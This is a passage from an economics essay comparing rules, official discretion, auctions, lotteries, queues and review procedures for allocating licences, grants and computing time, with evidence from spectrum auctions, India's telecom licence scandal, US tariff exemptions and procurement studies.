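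When b is 0.1, the official can credibly report only whether merit lies above or below 0.3. The minister then grants 0.65 or 0.15, the average merit in each group. When merit is exactly 0.3, the official would like to grant 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, and so has no reason to lie about which side the applicant is on. The loss is 0.0308, about three times what it would be if the minister let the official decide. Keeping the power to overrule an expert can therefore do more harm than the expert's bias would.

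Licences may be different, because the answer is usually yes or no. *Accept or Reject* examines decisions of this kind, such as whether a bank should approve a mortgage that a loan officer recommends. When the decision-maker also has private information, taking advice works better than either delegating or requiring both parties to agree. Export licensing fits fairly well, since intelligence agencies may know things about a Chinese buyer that the licensing officer does not. Computing time is more like grants, which can vary in size.

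Officials may not welcome being asked to report what they know. Melumad and Shibano found that when a decision-maker and an informed party disagree enough, introducing communication between them helps the decision-maker and hurts the informed party. An agency's objections to a new reporting procedure are therefore weak evidence that the procedure is bad.

### What the model omits

In the model, the official favours every applicant equally. This describes an agency that is too generous to industry in general, but not an official who helps friends. Suppose an official adds 0.3 for one applicant in three and nothing for the rest. The average bias is still 0.1, but the loss is 0.03 instead of 0.01, because squaring gives larger biases more weight. A two-category rule, with a loss of 0.0208, would then do better than this official.

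A fixed budget protects better against an official who is equally generous to everyone than against one who favours particular applicants. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that a government gains by linking two decisions, so that an official who wants a higher grant in one has to accept a lower grant in the other. In the simplest version, the official divides a fixed total of half a unit per applicant. Equal generosity then has no effect, because the official cannot raise every grant, and with ten applicants the loss is 0.0083 however large b is. But an official who favours one applicant in three can still give them more by giving the others less, and the loss from this is about 0.02 even with a very large number of applicants.

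Bias can also change with merit, for example if officials are more tempted to rescue weak applicants than to inflate strong ones. *Random Cap* (2026) studies a government that sets its cap at random to guarantee against bad outcomes. The paper assumes a constant bias, which it identifies as its more restrictive economic assumption, and warns that an upper limit alone may not be enough when bias varies. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets bias rise or fall steadily with the facts of the case. Where bias is constant or falling, the best scheme has a fixed default, then a gap, then a range within which the official may choose, with random boundaries. Designing the right limits therefore requires knowing the pattern of an official's bias, which officials have good reason to hide.

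The model assumes that the rule's boundaries and grants are set without bias. If the drafter favours applicants by the same b, and adds b to the grant in every category, the loss becomes 1/(12n²) + b². This is always worse than leaving the decision to an equally biased official, because the public bears the loss from both the bias and the crude categories. The case for rules therefore depends on drafters being harder to influence than the officials who apply them.

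Applicants can also game a boundary. Under the two-category rule, crossing it raises a grant from 0.25 to 0.75. If every applicant with a merit above 0.3 gets into the upper category, the loss rises to 0.0408, slightly more than under the uncapped official with a bias of 0.2.

Finally, the official learns x perfectly and at no cost. A real official has to investigate, often by asking the applicant, who decides what to reveal. Some studies of public procurement find that officials buy better when they have more freedom, so their knowledge can be useful. But an honest official whose estimates are typically off by 0.15 produces a loss of 0.0225, more than the two-category rule does. If the official also has a bias of 0.1, the typical error has to stay below about 0.104 for judgment to produce a smaller loss than the rule, even before counting investigators' salaries.

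## The case for auctions, lotteries and independent procedures

Supporters of the third position would rather not rely on drafters or officials being unbiased. They argue that who makes the selection, how it is made and who reviews it matter more than the choice between rules and judgment. A minister can help a friend under either, but will find it harder if the permission goes to the highest bidder, or if another agency must agree to the decision and a court can read the reasons for it.

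### Auctions and lotteries

In an auction, applicants reveal what a permission is worth to them, because anyone who exaggerates risks overpaying. Suppose the licence worth $50 million to one firm is worth $40 million to a second and $30 million to a third. If the price rises until one bidder is left, the first firm wins at about $40 million. The government collects most of the rent, and the firm keeps about $10 million. Kwerel and Strack (2001) point out in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that the government can spend a winning bid or use it to cut taxes, whereas money spent on lobbying is wasted. Both worked for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US radio spectrum and was then running auctions.

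An official can still help the first firm by excluding the second. The price would then fall to $30 million, saving the winner $10 million.

Auctions favour applicants with money. Kwerel and Strack reply that investors will back whichever firm has the best business plan, so licences go to the firms that value them most and not simply to the richest. This argument is fairly convincing for telephone companies, whose profits repay the investors, but much less so for a university group whose research might benefit the public without earning anything. Auctioning chip export licences could be dangerous, because the highest bidder might want the chips for a weapons programme.

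Bidders can also collude. Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe "code bidding", in which a company put the number of a market in the last digits of its bid to tell rivals which licences to leave alone. Only a small fraction of bidders commonly used such signals, but Cramton and Schwartz found that those bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it. The FCC later made bidders choose from a short list of increments, which made it harder to code messages in the digits.

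A lottery reveals nothing about applicants beyond whether they meet the conditions for entry. It gives them all the same chance, including weak applicants and those who only want to resell the permission. Applicants can manipulate it by entering many times, and officials can add a friend to the list or tamper with the draw. Holding the draw in public makes tampering harder, but a friend added to the list beforehand still has a chance of winning. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (2020) describes a public lottery for large cash grants, which the organisers chose so that participants would consider it impartial. Representatives of both organisations involved attended every draw.

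### Queues, token budgets and shared clusters

A queue rewards whoever applies first. Applicants may be early because they need the resource or because somebody told them when to apply. Queues also favour firms that have their paperwork and money ready, and an official can manipulate a queue by leaking the opening date, moving the closing date or changing what counts as joining.

Equal budgets of tokens work like an auction without money. A computing centre might give each research group 100 tokens a month to bid for time on the machines. Every group gets the same budget, so a rich group cannot outbid a poor one. Tokens spent on Monday are not available on Friday, so the bids show when each group needs the machines most, but not whose research is better. Equal budgets also favour groups with modest needs, since a group that wants 1,000 chips gets no more tokens than one that wants ten. Groups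 can cheat by registering twice, buying tokens privately or agreeing not to bid against each other.

Dominant resource fairness (DRF), which Ghodsi and colleagues introduced in 2011, divides a computing cluster among users who need different mixtures of chips, memory and other resources. A user's dominant resource is the one their jobs use the largest share of. As *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) explains, DRF makes these shares as equal as possible without wasting capacity.

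Suppose a cluster has 100 AI chips and 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Each of laboratory A's jobs needs 1 percent of the chips (1 chip) and 4 percent of the memory (40 gigabytes), so memory is A's dominant resource. Each of laboratory B's jobs needs 4 percent of the chips (4 chips) and 1 percent of the memory (10 gigabytes), so chips are B's dominant resource. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) gives each laboratory 20 jobs. A then has 80 percent of the memory, B has 80 percent of the chips, and nothing is left over. If the operator split each resource in half, each laboratory could run only 12 jobs.

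DRF gives A little reason to lie about its needs. If A claimed that each job needed 2 chips, the cluster would run out of chips sooner and A would get only 16 jobs. A rival method, proportional fairness, chooses an allocation where any change would cause percentage losses at least as large as the percentage gains. Under that method, the same lie would raise A from 20 jobs to 21 and cut B from 20 to 14. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) calls DRF the first multi-resource method to combine resistance to lying with other desirable properties, such as leaving nobody worse off than under an equal split. However, *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) reports an adversarial strategy that makes DRF give more to users who inflate their demands, so an operator should probably still compare what users claim with what they use.

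A simpler trick is for A to register as two separate users, in which case it would run 22 jobs and B would run 11. An official could openly give A much the same advantage, since DRF allows some users to have more weight than others and somebody has to set the weights. DRF also applies only to users who already have access to the cluster, and public programmes generally decide who gets access by peer review of computing requests.

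### What a lottery does to a favour

Suppose a computing programme has 10 places and 40 applicants, of whom 20 meet a quality bar. If the programme ranks applicants and takes the top 10, a favour that lifts the 15th-ranked applicant into the top 10 wins it a place it would otherwise have missed. If the programme instead draws 10 names at random from the 20 who qualify, each has a one-in-two chance, and the same favour would not improve that applicant's odds.

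Letting an unqualified applicant into a lottery is still a valuable favour. If 20 qualified applicants are competing for 10 places, adding one more gives the favoured applicant a 48 percent chance and lowers everyone else's from 50 percent by only about 2.4 percentage points. Under ranking, the same favour takes a whole place from one applicant, who then has a strong reason to complain. No entrant in the lottery loses enough to make an investigation worthwhile, much as no American consumer lost enough from the oil quotas Stigler described to make studying them worthwhile.

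The lottery also lowers the quality of the applicants selected. If the scores are accurate, it picks on average only five of the ten best. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a funder who knows how scores relate to quality can always do at least as well, on average, by choosing without a draw. Uncertainty about quality therefore justifies a lottery only if the funder also distrusts its model of how scores relate to quality, or the people who produce the scores.

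Many research funders already use partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand started using one in 2013. Like the European Research Council and the British Academy, it draws at random from all proposals above a threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower draw. It estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal, then treats the last proposal it could afford as a provisional funding line. Proposals whose whole range lies above the line are funded, those whose whole range lies below it are rejected, and the rest enter the draw. According to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021), the foundation chose fairly narrow ranges to keep the draw small because lotteries are controversial, and it tells applicants that a draw is possible. The foundation would have to fix the width of the ranges before seeing the scores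 to prevent anyone from choosing a width that helps a particular applicant.

In all these designs, an applicant's chance of selection jumps sharply at the bar. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) used review data from the Swiss foundation and two AI conferences, and found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing lotteries. The paper proposes a "clipped linear lottery", in which the chance of selection rises in a straight line with the score but stays between 0 and 1.

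To apply this to the 40 applicants, suppose their scores run from 40 for the best down to 1, one point apart, and each point adds 5 percentage points to the chance of selection. With ten places to fill, the best applicant has a 97.5 percent chance, the 20th has a 2.5 percent chance, and those below have none. The table shows how much each favour changes an applicant's chance.

| Favour | Ranking | Equal lottery above the bar | Clipped linear lottery |
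|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the 15th applicant level with or just past the 10th | 0 to 100% | 50% to 50% | 28% to 51% |
| Lifts the 21st applicant just over the bar | 0 to 0 | 0 to 48% | 0 to 2% |

The clipped lottery protects best against small favours to proposals near the bar. But a favour that raises a proposal's score can improve its chances all the way up the scale, whereas the equal lottery gives every proposal above the bar the same chance. A programme should prefer the clipped lottery if it worries about who gets into the pool, and the equal lottery, ideally with a bar that outsiders can check, if it worries about how reviewers rank good proposals.

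### American radio licences

*Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the US government has used hearings, lotteries and auctions to allocate radio licences. At first the government gave licences to whoever asked first. Under the Radio Act of 1927, officials began to hold comparative hearings when several applicants wanted the same licence, and chose the one they thought would best serve the public interest. Critics complained that the FCC, which took over this work in 1934, often chose among acceptable applicants because of trivial differences or political favouritism. Hearings could also take years.

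In 1982 Congress let the FCC assign licences by lottery, on the theory that it did not matter which qualified applicant won. But winners could resell them, and some made tens of millions of dollars. This attracted speculators, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular telephone licences. The lottery stopped officials from choosing the winners but left the rent in place, and people competed for it by filing applications. Krueger had predicted much the same for import licences divided among everyone who applied.

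Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the first, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten national paging licences. The FCC (1999) told Congress that hearings had taken an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. These are the agency's own figures for different periods and probably different kinds of licence, so the mechanism may not explain the whole difference. The evidence is stronger on speed and revenue than on favouritism, which nobody measured directly. Still, a sale to the highest bidder clearly leaves less room for favouritism than a hearing about the public interest.

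Congress complicated the auctions by also trying to help small businesses win licences. Only small firms and firms owned by women or minorities could bid in the C block auction, and winners could pay over ten years at low interest. Bids averaged about $1.35 per person per megahertz, against $0.51 in an earlier auction that was open to large companies. Bazelon and colleagues attribute between a third and two-thirds of the increase to the cheap credit. Two winners defaulted almost immediately, and the second-largest winner later sought bankruptcy protection while owing the government $1.3 billion. The generous terms seem to have attracted bidders who could not pay, and the government had to try to collect from them.

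### India's queue

Officials can manipulate a first-come, first-served rule, even though it appears to leave them nothing to decide. India's telecommunications department used such a rule to allocate mobile telephone licences that came with radio spectrum. It charged a fee set in 2001, which was far below the licences' value by 2007. The judgment by Singhvi (2012) in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India* describes how the minister in charge manipulated the rule.

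On 24 September 2007 the department announced that it would accept applications until 1 October. In November the minister decided to consider only those received by 25 September, which helped some property companies that had applied on 24 September. On 7 January 2008 the minister also changed how the queue worked, so that priority depended on how quickly an applicant met the conditions in the department's letter of intent, including payment, rather than on when it had applied. The department kept the new cut-off secret, and the public learned of both changes only on 10 January, when the department issued the letters. Applicants with inside contacts had already prepared their bank drafts and guarantees. Some companies that had applied in 2004 or 2006 ended up behind others that had applied in August or September 2007.

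Three of the successful applicants soon transferred shares to foreign companies for a total of about 245 billion rupees. India's Supreme Court cancelled the licences in 2012 and ordered the government to award new ones by auction. Singhvi wrote that any queue for public property gives an advantage to people who can learn from officials what the state is about to give away.

In the criminal case, a trial court acquitted the minister and the other defendants in 2017, finding that the prosecution had failed to prove any charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Kejriwal acquittal*, the Delhi High Court admitted an appeal in March 2024, but arguments had not begun by early 2026. The Supreme Court, by contrast, could cancel the licences because the procedure was arbitrary, without proof of a bribe beyond reasonable doubt. This is a practical argument for procedural safeguards, since a court can often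 establish that an official moved a date long before it can establish why.

The Indian case also weakens the claim that independent advice is enough. An independent regulator had recommended keeping the 2001 fee, and the Supreme Court found that this recommendation gave the minister a pretext. A commission that included the finance ministry's top official could have objected, but on 7 January the minister had its 9 January meeting postponed.

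### Judgment under review

Where neither a sale nor a draw is suitable, the third position calls for structured discretion, meaning judgment bounded by limits, written reasons, publication and review by someone else. Written reasons commit the gatekeeper to an account of the decision that later evidence can contradict. Publishing them lets applicants compare their treatment with others'. Sunstein's method of comparing each case with earlier ones also depends on written reasons. When two companies accused the FCC of abandoning earlier rulings by one of its bureaus, a US appeals court replied that the rulings did not bind the agency because the bureau had not explained them.

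The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) offered a 25 percent auction discount to companies with average revenues of no more than $15 million a year. Millett (2022), in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, recounts how two new companies with virtually no revenue won licences for $13.3 billion and claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion. DISH, a large telecommunications company, owned 85 percent of each and financed about 98 percent of their bids. Both companies passed the revenue test on their own, but the FCC also counted the revenue of anyone who really controlled an applicant, and it judged control case by case using six published factors. After several other parties objected, the FCC refused the discounts in a written order in August 2015, and the court upheld its finding that DISH was in control. The FCC had to use judgment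 to identify DISH's control, which neither the auction price nor the companies' own revenues revealed, and its published factors made that judgment easier to defend in court.

Requiring several agencies to vote makes it harder to win approval through lobbying. Suppose a lobbyist has a 20 percent chance of winning over any one agency. If two of three agencies must approve, and their decisions are independent, the lobbyist succeeds about 10 percent of the time. If all three must approve, the chance falls below 1 percent. But unanimity gives each agency a veto, so a rival with the same 20 percent chance at each agency could block a deserving application about 49 percent of the time. These figures don't hold if all three agencies answer to the same president or minister, who may be able to move them together. Voting also offers no protection if the gatekeeper can cancel the meeting, as the Indian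 minister showed.

Recusal, in which officials step aside from cases where they have a personal stake, works only if someone else can enforce it and choose the replacement. Randomising that choice can help. Goldberg and colleagues explain that some computer science conferences randomise part of the assignment of papers to reviewers, so that an author and a reviewer who have agreed to cheat cannot count on being matched. A regulator could assign auditors to AI companies in a similar way.

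Appeals protect an applicant from an unfair refusal better than they protect the public from an unfair approval, because a successful applicant will not appeal. Rivals can sometimes challenge an approval, as they could in the FCC case, but they usually cannot in US export licensing.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad decision lasts. Bazelon and colleagues describe limited licence terms as a kind of insurance against unforeseen problems, with some loss of efficiency. For AI chips, Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically revisiting which technologies a government controls. But the holder of an expiring permission must please the gatekeeper again at every renewal, which gives officials repeated chances to ask for something. Auctioning the permission again when it expires avoids this, as does renewing it automatically for anyone who still meets published conditions.

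### Delay and the cost of procedure

Critics object that these procedures are slow and favour applicants with large staffs. The FCC's auction ended in early 2015, but the companies' challenge lasted until June 2022, partly because the court found in 2017 that the FCC should have given them a chance to renegotiate with DISH. When a technology is changing fast, a correct decision may be worth little if it arrives seven years late. Legal fees that a chip exporter would hardly notice could also use up half the value of a $100,000 grant of computing time.

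Defenders reply that unstructured discretion also favours well-staffed applicants, who can afford to hire lobbyists and former officials, and that it does so out of public view. Procedures can also vary with the stakes. In its auctions, the FCC required a short form with basic information from every bidder and a long form only from the winners. Under the same principle, a small computing grant would involve a brief form and a quick appeal, while only large licences would require interagency votes and published opinions.

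Shorter application forms save less effort when a programme still chooses the best proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that applicants' effort depends on the value and number of awards, not on the format of the proposal. It describes a funder that switched to two-stage applications, which barely reduced applicants' total workload, and then abandoned the system. In the paper's model, a partial lottery saves effort because applicants compete only to enter the draw and gain nothing by outdoing others who qualify. When the paper appeared, there was no empirical comparison of partial lotteries with conventional competitions.

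Some delay comes from general administrative law rather than safeguards against favouritism. For one spectrum auction, Congress exempted the FCC from several requirements, including paperwork reviews, which typically took 150 days, and approval of its definition of a small business, which had taken four to nineteen months. With these exemptions, the FCC expected the process from proposed rules to payment to take just over a year instead of the usual 18 to 24 months. It also warned that the deadline might leave no time to consider objections to the auction's rules before bidding began, which would remove a check on the rule-writers.

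## Do officials with discretion favour the politically connected?

Advocates of fixed rules predict that connected firms do better wherever officials have discretion. Chip licences are too few and too secret to test this well. Researchers have instead studied tariff exemptions and government contracts, which number in the thousands, by matching the companies' names against lists of donors and politicians. Most of these studies find favouritism. Several also find that officials with more discretion buy better goods, pay less or finish projects sooner.

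### Exemptions from the China tariffs

In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on most imports from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product. The USTR said it would consider whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would severely harm American interests, and whether the product mattered to "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan. It judged requests case by case, with no single criterion deciding the outcome, and applicants could not formally appeal. They filed nearly 53,000 requests, and the USTR granted about 13 percent.

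Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies, of which the USTR approved 1,022 (14.6 percent). They compared each decision with the company's lobbying and with donations by its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and passes it to candidates. The figures are from the 2016 election cycle, so the companies could hardly have donated to escape these tariffs. The estimates in the table also account for the company's size, finances and industry, the type of product and the round of tariffs.

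| Feature of the request | Change in the chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans one standard deviation higher | +3.94 |
| Donations to Democrats one standard deviation higher | −3.40 |
| Lobbying spending one standard deviation higher | +2.15 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Finished product, not a part | −1.7 (not statistically significant) |
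| Product covered by Made in China 2025 | −67.3 |

The first three rows show the effect of a typical difference between companies, while the others compare products with and without a feature. The published criteria clearly mattered, since the USTR almost never exempted a product covered by the Chinese plan. Politics affected which of the other requests succeeded. Fotak and colleagues estimate that donations and lobbying together added 94 approvals, about 10 percent. This net figure understates how many decisions changed, because some companies lost exemptions they would otherwise have won.

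Judging by share prices, an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company. The extra Republican donations in the first row were therefore worth about $2 million per request, even though an exemption covered everyone who imported the same product, which could include a favoured company's rivals.

The pattern looks more like patronage than capture. Officials refused most of the importers' requests, but importers that had supported the president's party did somewhat better than those that had supported the opposition.

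### Favour or information?

Lobbyists may win exemptions by offering officials political support or by giving them useful information. Either could explain a link between lobbying and success, so Fotak and colleagues rely mainly on donations. A company that gave to Democrats presumably knows as much about its supply chain as one that gave to Republicans, and has as much reason to explain the harm a tariff would do. If officials responded only to information, donating to the opposition should not have reduced a company's chances of an exemption.

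Donations to senators, especially those on the committee overseeing the exemptions, had a larger effect per dollar. Companies were also more likely to win exemptions if they hired lobbyists who had worked in the administration or later joined it. But donations to Trump's inauguration made no measurable difference, which doesn't fit a simple theory of payment and reward. The results for party donations held up in many checks, including one that excluded companies from Republican states. The lobbying result was weaker and lost statistical significance in some of these checks, for example when Fotak and colleagues allowed for differences between states.

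Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied 52,746 requests, including those from private companies. They used lobbying disclosures to identify who had lobbied on these particular tariffs, and found that this lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points. They interpret lobbying as a costly signal. Any company can write on a form that a tariff will hurt it, but paying a lobbyist to repeat the claim makes it more believable.

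On this view, the USTR wanted to limit damage to the American economy while granting few exemptions, so it listened most to large employers. Among companies that produce goods, lobbying raised the chance of approval by about 40 percentage points for large firms and 45 for very large ones, but by only 4 for small firms, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Very large firms with subsidiaries in China gained essentially nothing from lobbying, perhaps because officials expected more of the benefit to go abroad. Political influence alone is a weak explanation for this last result, but it more easily explains the advantage of size, since large companies have more to offer politicians.

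Eldes and colleagues also found no sign that lobbying worked better for Republican donors. This result and that of Fotak and colleagues can both be true, because Fotak and colleagues tested whether donors did better at a given level of lobbying, not whether donations made lobbying more effective. A company could benefit from its donations whether or not it lobbied.

Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, estimates that lobbying reduced the total welfare loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent. In Yan's model, each company knows how much harm a tariff does and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to lobby, which gives the government an imperfect signal of the harm. Part of the reduction came from better-chosen exemptions and part from a lower average tariff. The government set the average at 20.7 percent instead of 24.3 percent because it anticipated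 that higher tariffs would cause more companies to spend money on lobbying.

However, Yan assumes that lobbying cannot change the government's political preferences. The model can therefore show how valuable lobbying could be as information, but not whether it also bought favours. Lobbying could plausibly have worked by informing officials, because a small staff had to assess tens of thousands of claims and often had only the applicants' word for them. Yan names export controls as another policy where officials depend on information from the companies they regulate.

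Officials probably learned something from lobbying about the harm from the tariffs, but party donations probably also affected who got relief. Even if officials had used the information honestly, they would have favoured companies that could afford to supply it. Only about 9 percent of applicants lobbied on the tariffs, and in Yan's model the fixed cost of lobbying deters many others.

### Contracts just below a threshold

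Many governments require an open auction for contracts above a certain value and let officials choose whom to invite below it. Suppose the threshold is $100,000. Without manipulation, there should be about as many contracts worth $99,000 as worth $101,000. If there are far more at $99,000, a pattern economists call bunching, officials have probably reduced their estimates or split up purchases to avoid an auction.

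Regression discontinuity uses the same threshold to measure the effect of discretion. A $99,000 contract is nearly the same as a $101,000 one, so if chance alone decides which side a contract falls on, a sudden difference in prices between the two sides must come from the procedure. Bunching undermines this reasoning because an official who wants to help a friend may deliberately choose $99,000, and the contracts below the threshold then differ in who awarded them as well as in the procedure used. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found this problem after the Czech Republic introduced such thresholds. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winning firm could hide its owners had tripled.

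In 2011, Hungary began letting public buyers invite as few as three firms to bid for goods and services contracts below 25 million forints, about $90,000. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found a spike in contracts just below this threshold that had not existed before the reform. Prices relative to the official estimate were 9 percent higher below the threshold than above it, and the winning firms were about 32 percent less productive. Szucs then used contracts from before the reform to correct for officials choosing their side of the threshold, and estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 8 percent and reduced the winners' productivity by 12 percent. Most of the productivity gap therefore came from the kind of buyer that sought discretion.

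Buyers also gave up more contract value to stay below the threshold when a politically connected firm was bidding, which suggests that many wanted discretion to help such firms. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), also concludes that discretion benefits firms connected to the central government's party. In the 2017 simulations, the best threshold was around 6 million forints rather than zero (an auction for every purchase), because a low limit leads corrupt buyers to make their contracts smaller.

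Italy made a similar change in July 2011, when it raised the ceiling for negotiated public works contracts from €500,000 to €1 million. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2018), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, studied 9,079 municipal tenders worth between €200,000 and €800,000. They compared changes in contracts above €500,000, which the reform affected, with changes in smaller ones, which already qualified for negotiation. The share won by firms with a current or former local politician among their managers or shareholders rose by 3.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent. The winners' productivity fell by about 9 percent.

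Officials seem to have favoured connected firms more when choosing the winner than when deciding whom to invite. The average number of bidders fell by 13, but the share of connected firms among the losers hardly changed. Excluding contracts close to the threshold made little difference to the results, so bunching probably does not explain them.

The Czech Republic lowered its threshold for simplified procedures in construction from 20 million to 10 million korunas in 2012, then raised it to 50 million in 2016. Because the threshold moved in both directions, the reforms allow a fairer test of discretion's effects. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, found that contracts bunched below the thresholds before and after the reforms. Reducing discretion in 2012 lowered final prices, but expanding it in 2016 did not raise them, which is hard to explain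 if discretion simply makes contracts more expensive.

Celis Galvez and colleagues found no efficiency gain on contracts awarded to connected firms. This finding is less certain because conference slides for the same study, *Discretion and Political Favoritism* (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, 2024), reported that connected firms' prices fell after the 2012 reform.

Other Czech evidence links donations to discretion more directly. Titl (2018) followed companies as control of regional governments changed hands. Companies that had donated 10 percent more to a party gained 0.5 to 0.6 percent in contract value when that party won power, and lost a similar amount when it lost power. As with the US tariff exemptions, how a company fared depended on which party it had supported. But the gains appeared only in contracts awarded under less restrictive procedures, which suggests that stricter procedures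 removed the advantage.

Bulgaria shows a similar pattern. *Procuring Low Growth* (Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper that uses data on 150,000 contracts, found that politically connected firms were 18 to 32 percent more likely to win. An earlier draft reported that connections raised the chance of winning by 20 to 41 percent in uncompetitive tenders but had no effect in competitive ones. Firms that won uncompetitive contracts charged 9 to 11 percent too much and became no more productive afterwards. A World Bank reviewer reran the paper's code and reproduced every result (Singh, 2026), which rules out calculation errors. Bulgarian law already followed EU rules, so the finding concerns how authorities ran their tenders more than what the law required.

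### Evidence that discretion helps

Some of the best evidence for discretion comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits caught fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, because its staff knew roughly which plants were dirtiest. In the researchers' model, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

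Random assignment is a weak rule to compare with discretion. A published formula based on industry, size and past violations might have found many of the same polluters. The experiment also tested how officials chose where to inspect, whereas a licensing official decides who receives a benefit. It therefore supports discretion in choosing which chip shipments to investigate more than in approving sales. A separate Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

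In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested discretion over purchases with about 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. They gave some officers powers that had belonged to the government accountants who approved their spending. Prices fell by about 9 percent without a drop in quality. The savings were larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay, by contrast, worked only where the accountant did not cause delays.

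This is strong evidence that an extra approval does not always protect public money. But the accountants had discretion too, and some used it badly. The experiment moved discretion from one official to another, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a written rule replaces the discretion of both.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) applied regression discontinuity to Italian public works. Where buyers could choose whom to invite, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the measured results were no worse and may have been better. Repeated wins don't show whether a buyer rehired a firm because it did good work or because it has friends in the town hall. Baltrunaite and colleagues found broadly comparable results on similar measures, and saw a problem only when they looked at political connections and productivity.

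*Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring corruption by matching more than 200,000 Italian tenders with a confidential list of people whom the authorities suspected of crimes. About 17 percent of contracts went to firms under investigation for corruption. Negotiated contracts were no more likely to go to such firms, except when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required, where the chance was 1.9 percentage points higher. The chance was 1 point higher for tenders that scored bids partly on criteria other than price.

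By 2012 Italian authorities negotiated 60 percent of contracts, up from 10 percent in 2006. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that this shift barely increased the number of contracts won by firms investigated for corruption but reduced delays by 14 percent. They conclude that Italy may have allowed too little discretion. Baltrunaite and colleagues, who studied firms with politicians among their shareholders, are more pessimistic. Both could be right, because such firms are not necessarily investigated for corruption.

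Higher prices can also reflect better products. In Brazil, public bodies could skip the auction for purchases below 8,000 reais. Fazio (2022), in *The Bright Side of Discretion in Public Procurement*, found seven times as many purchases just below this limit as just above it, at prices about 23 percent higher. The gap fell to about 12 percent when comparing purchases of the same brand, which suggests that about half of it was due to better goods. In hospitals, differences in quality explained the whole gap.

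Hospitals that bought more of their essential medicines without auctions had slightly lower death rates, though this may be because better-managed hospitals use discretion more. Other agencies used discretion to buy premium pens and printer cartridges. Even so, Fazio's results suggest that studies can mislead when they treat every price increase as waste. Politically connected firms won more often without auctions, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when Fazio compared purchases of the same brand.

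### Incentives, capacity and oversight

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Those most favourable to discretion mainly looked at prices, delays, quality or pollution, while the least favourable looked at who won. An official can do a friend a favour and still get a road built on time, so evidence of good performance does not rule out favouritism.

The officials also had different incentives to use their discretion well. The Gujarat regulator wanted to find heavy polluters and gained nothing obvious from visiting a clean plant. The USTR answered to a president whose party had received money from some applicants. In Italy, Decarolis and colleagues found that officials under investigation were more likely to choose the two riskier kinds of tender, but that municipalities with at least one such official used those tenders less. They suggest that higher authorities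 restrict discretion where they suspect corruption. If so, the harm they measured was modest partly because discretion was allowed mostly in less corrupt places, and extending it everywhere could do more damage.

The effect of discretion also depends on how capable officials are. Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022), in *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, compared procurement laws and results in 187 countries and found that stricter laws went with better results only where the public sector had low capacity. They argue that strict rules hinder capable officials, who can use discretion well, but prevent some of the worst decisions by less capable ones. A comparison between countries cannot prove this, because countries with strict laws differ in many other ways. But Baltrunaite and colleagues found much the same pattern within Italy, where discretion helped connected firms mainly in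 municipalities with less educated officials and politicians, less transparency and a higher risk of corruption.

This explanation does not fully account for the tariff exemptions. The United States has a capable public sector by most standards, yet party donations still affected the decisions. The USTR's exemption staff were overwhelmed, but that explains rushed decisions better than it explains why the errors favoured one party's donors.

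Outside oversight seems to help, though nobody has isolated its effect. Fotak and colleagues also examined 14,671 requests for exemption from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department decided these with other agencies' help, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Neither donations nor lobbying made a difference, which Fotak and colleagues attribute to greater oversight and transparency. Publishing the requests cannot be the whole reason, since the USTR also published its requests and let other companies comment on them. The Commerce Department also approved nearly 89 percent of requests, so even perfect influence could have raised the average applicant's chance by only about 11 percentage points.

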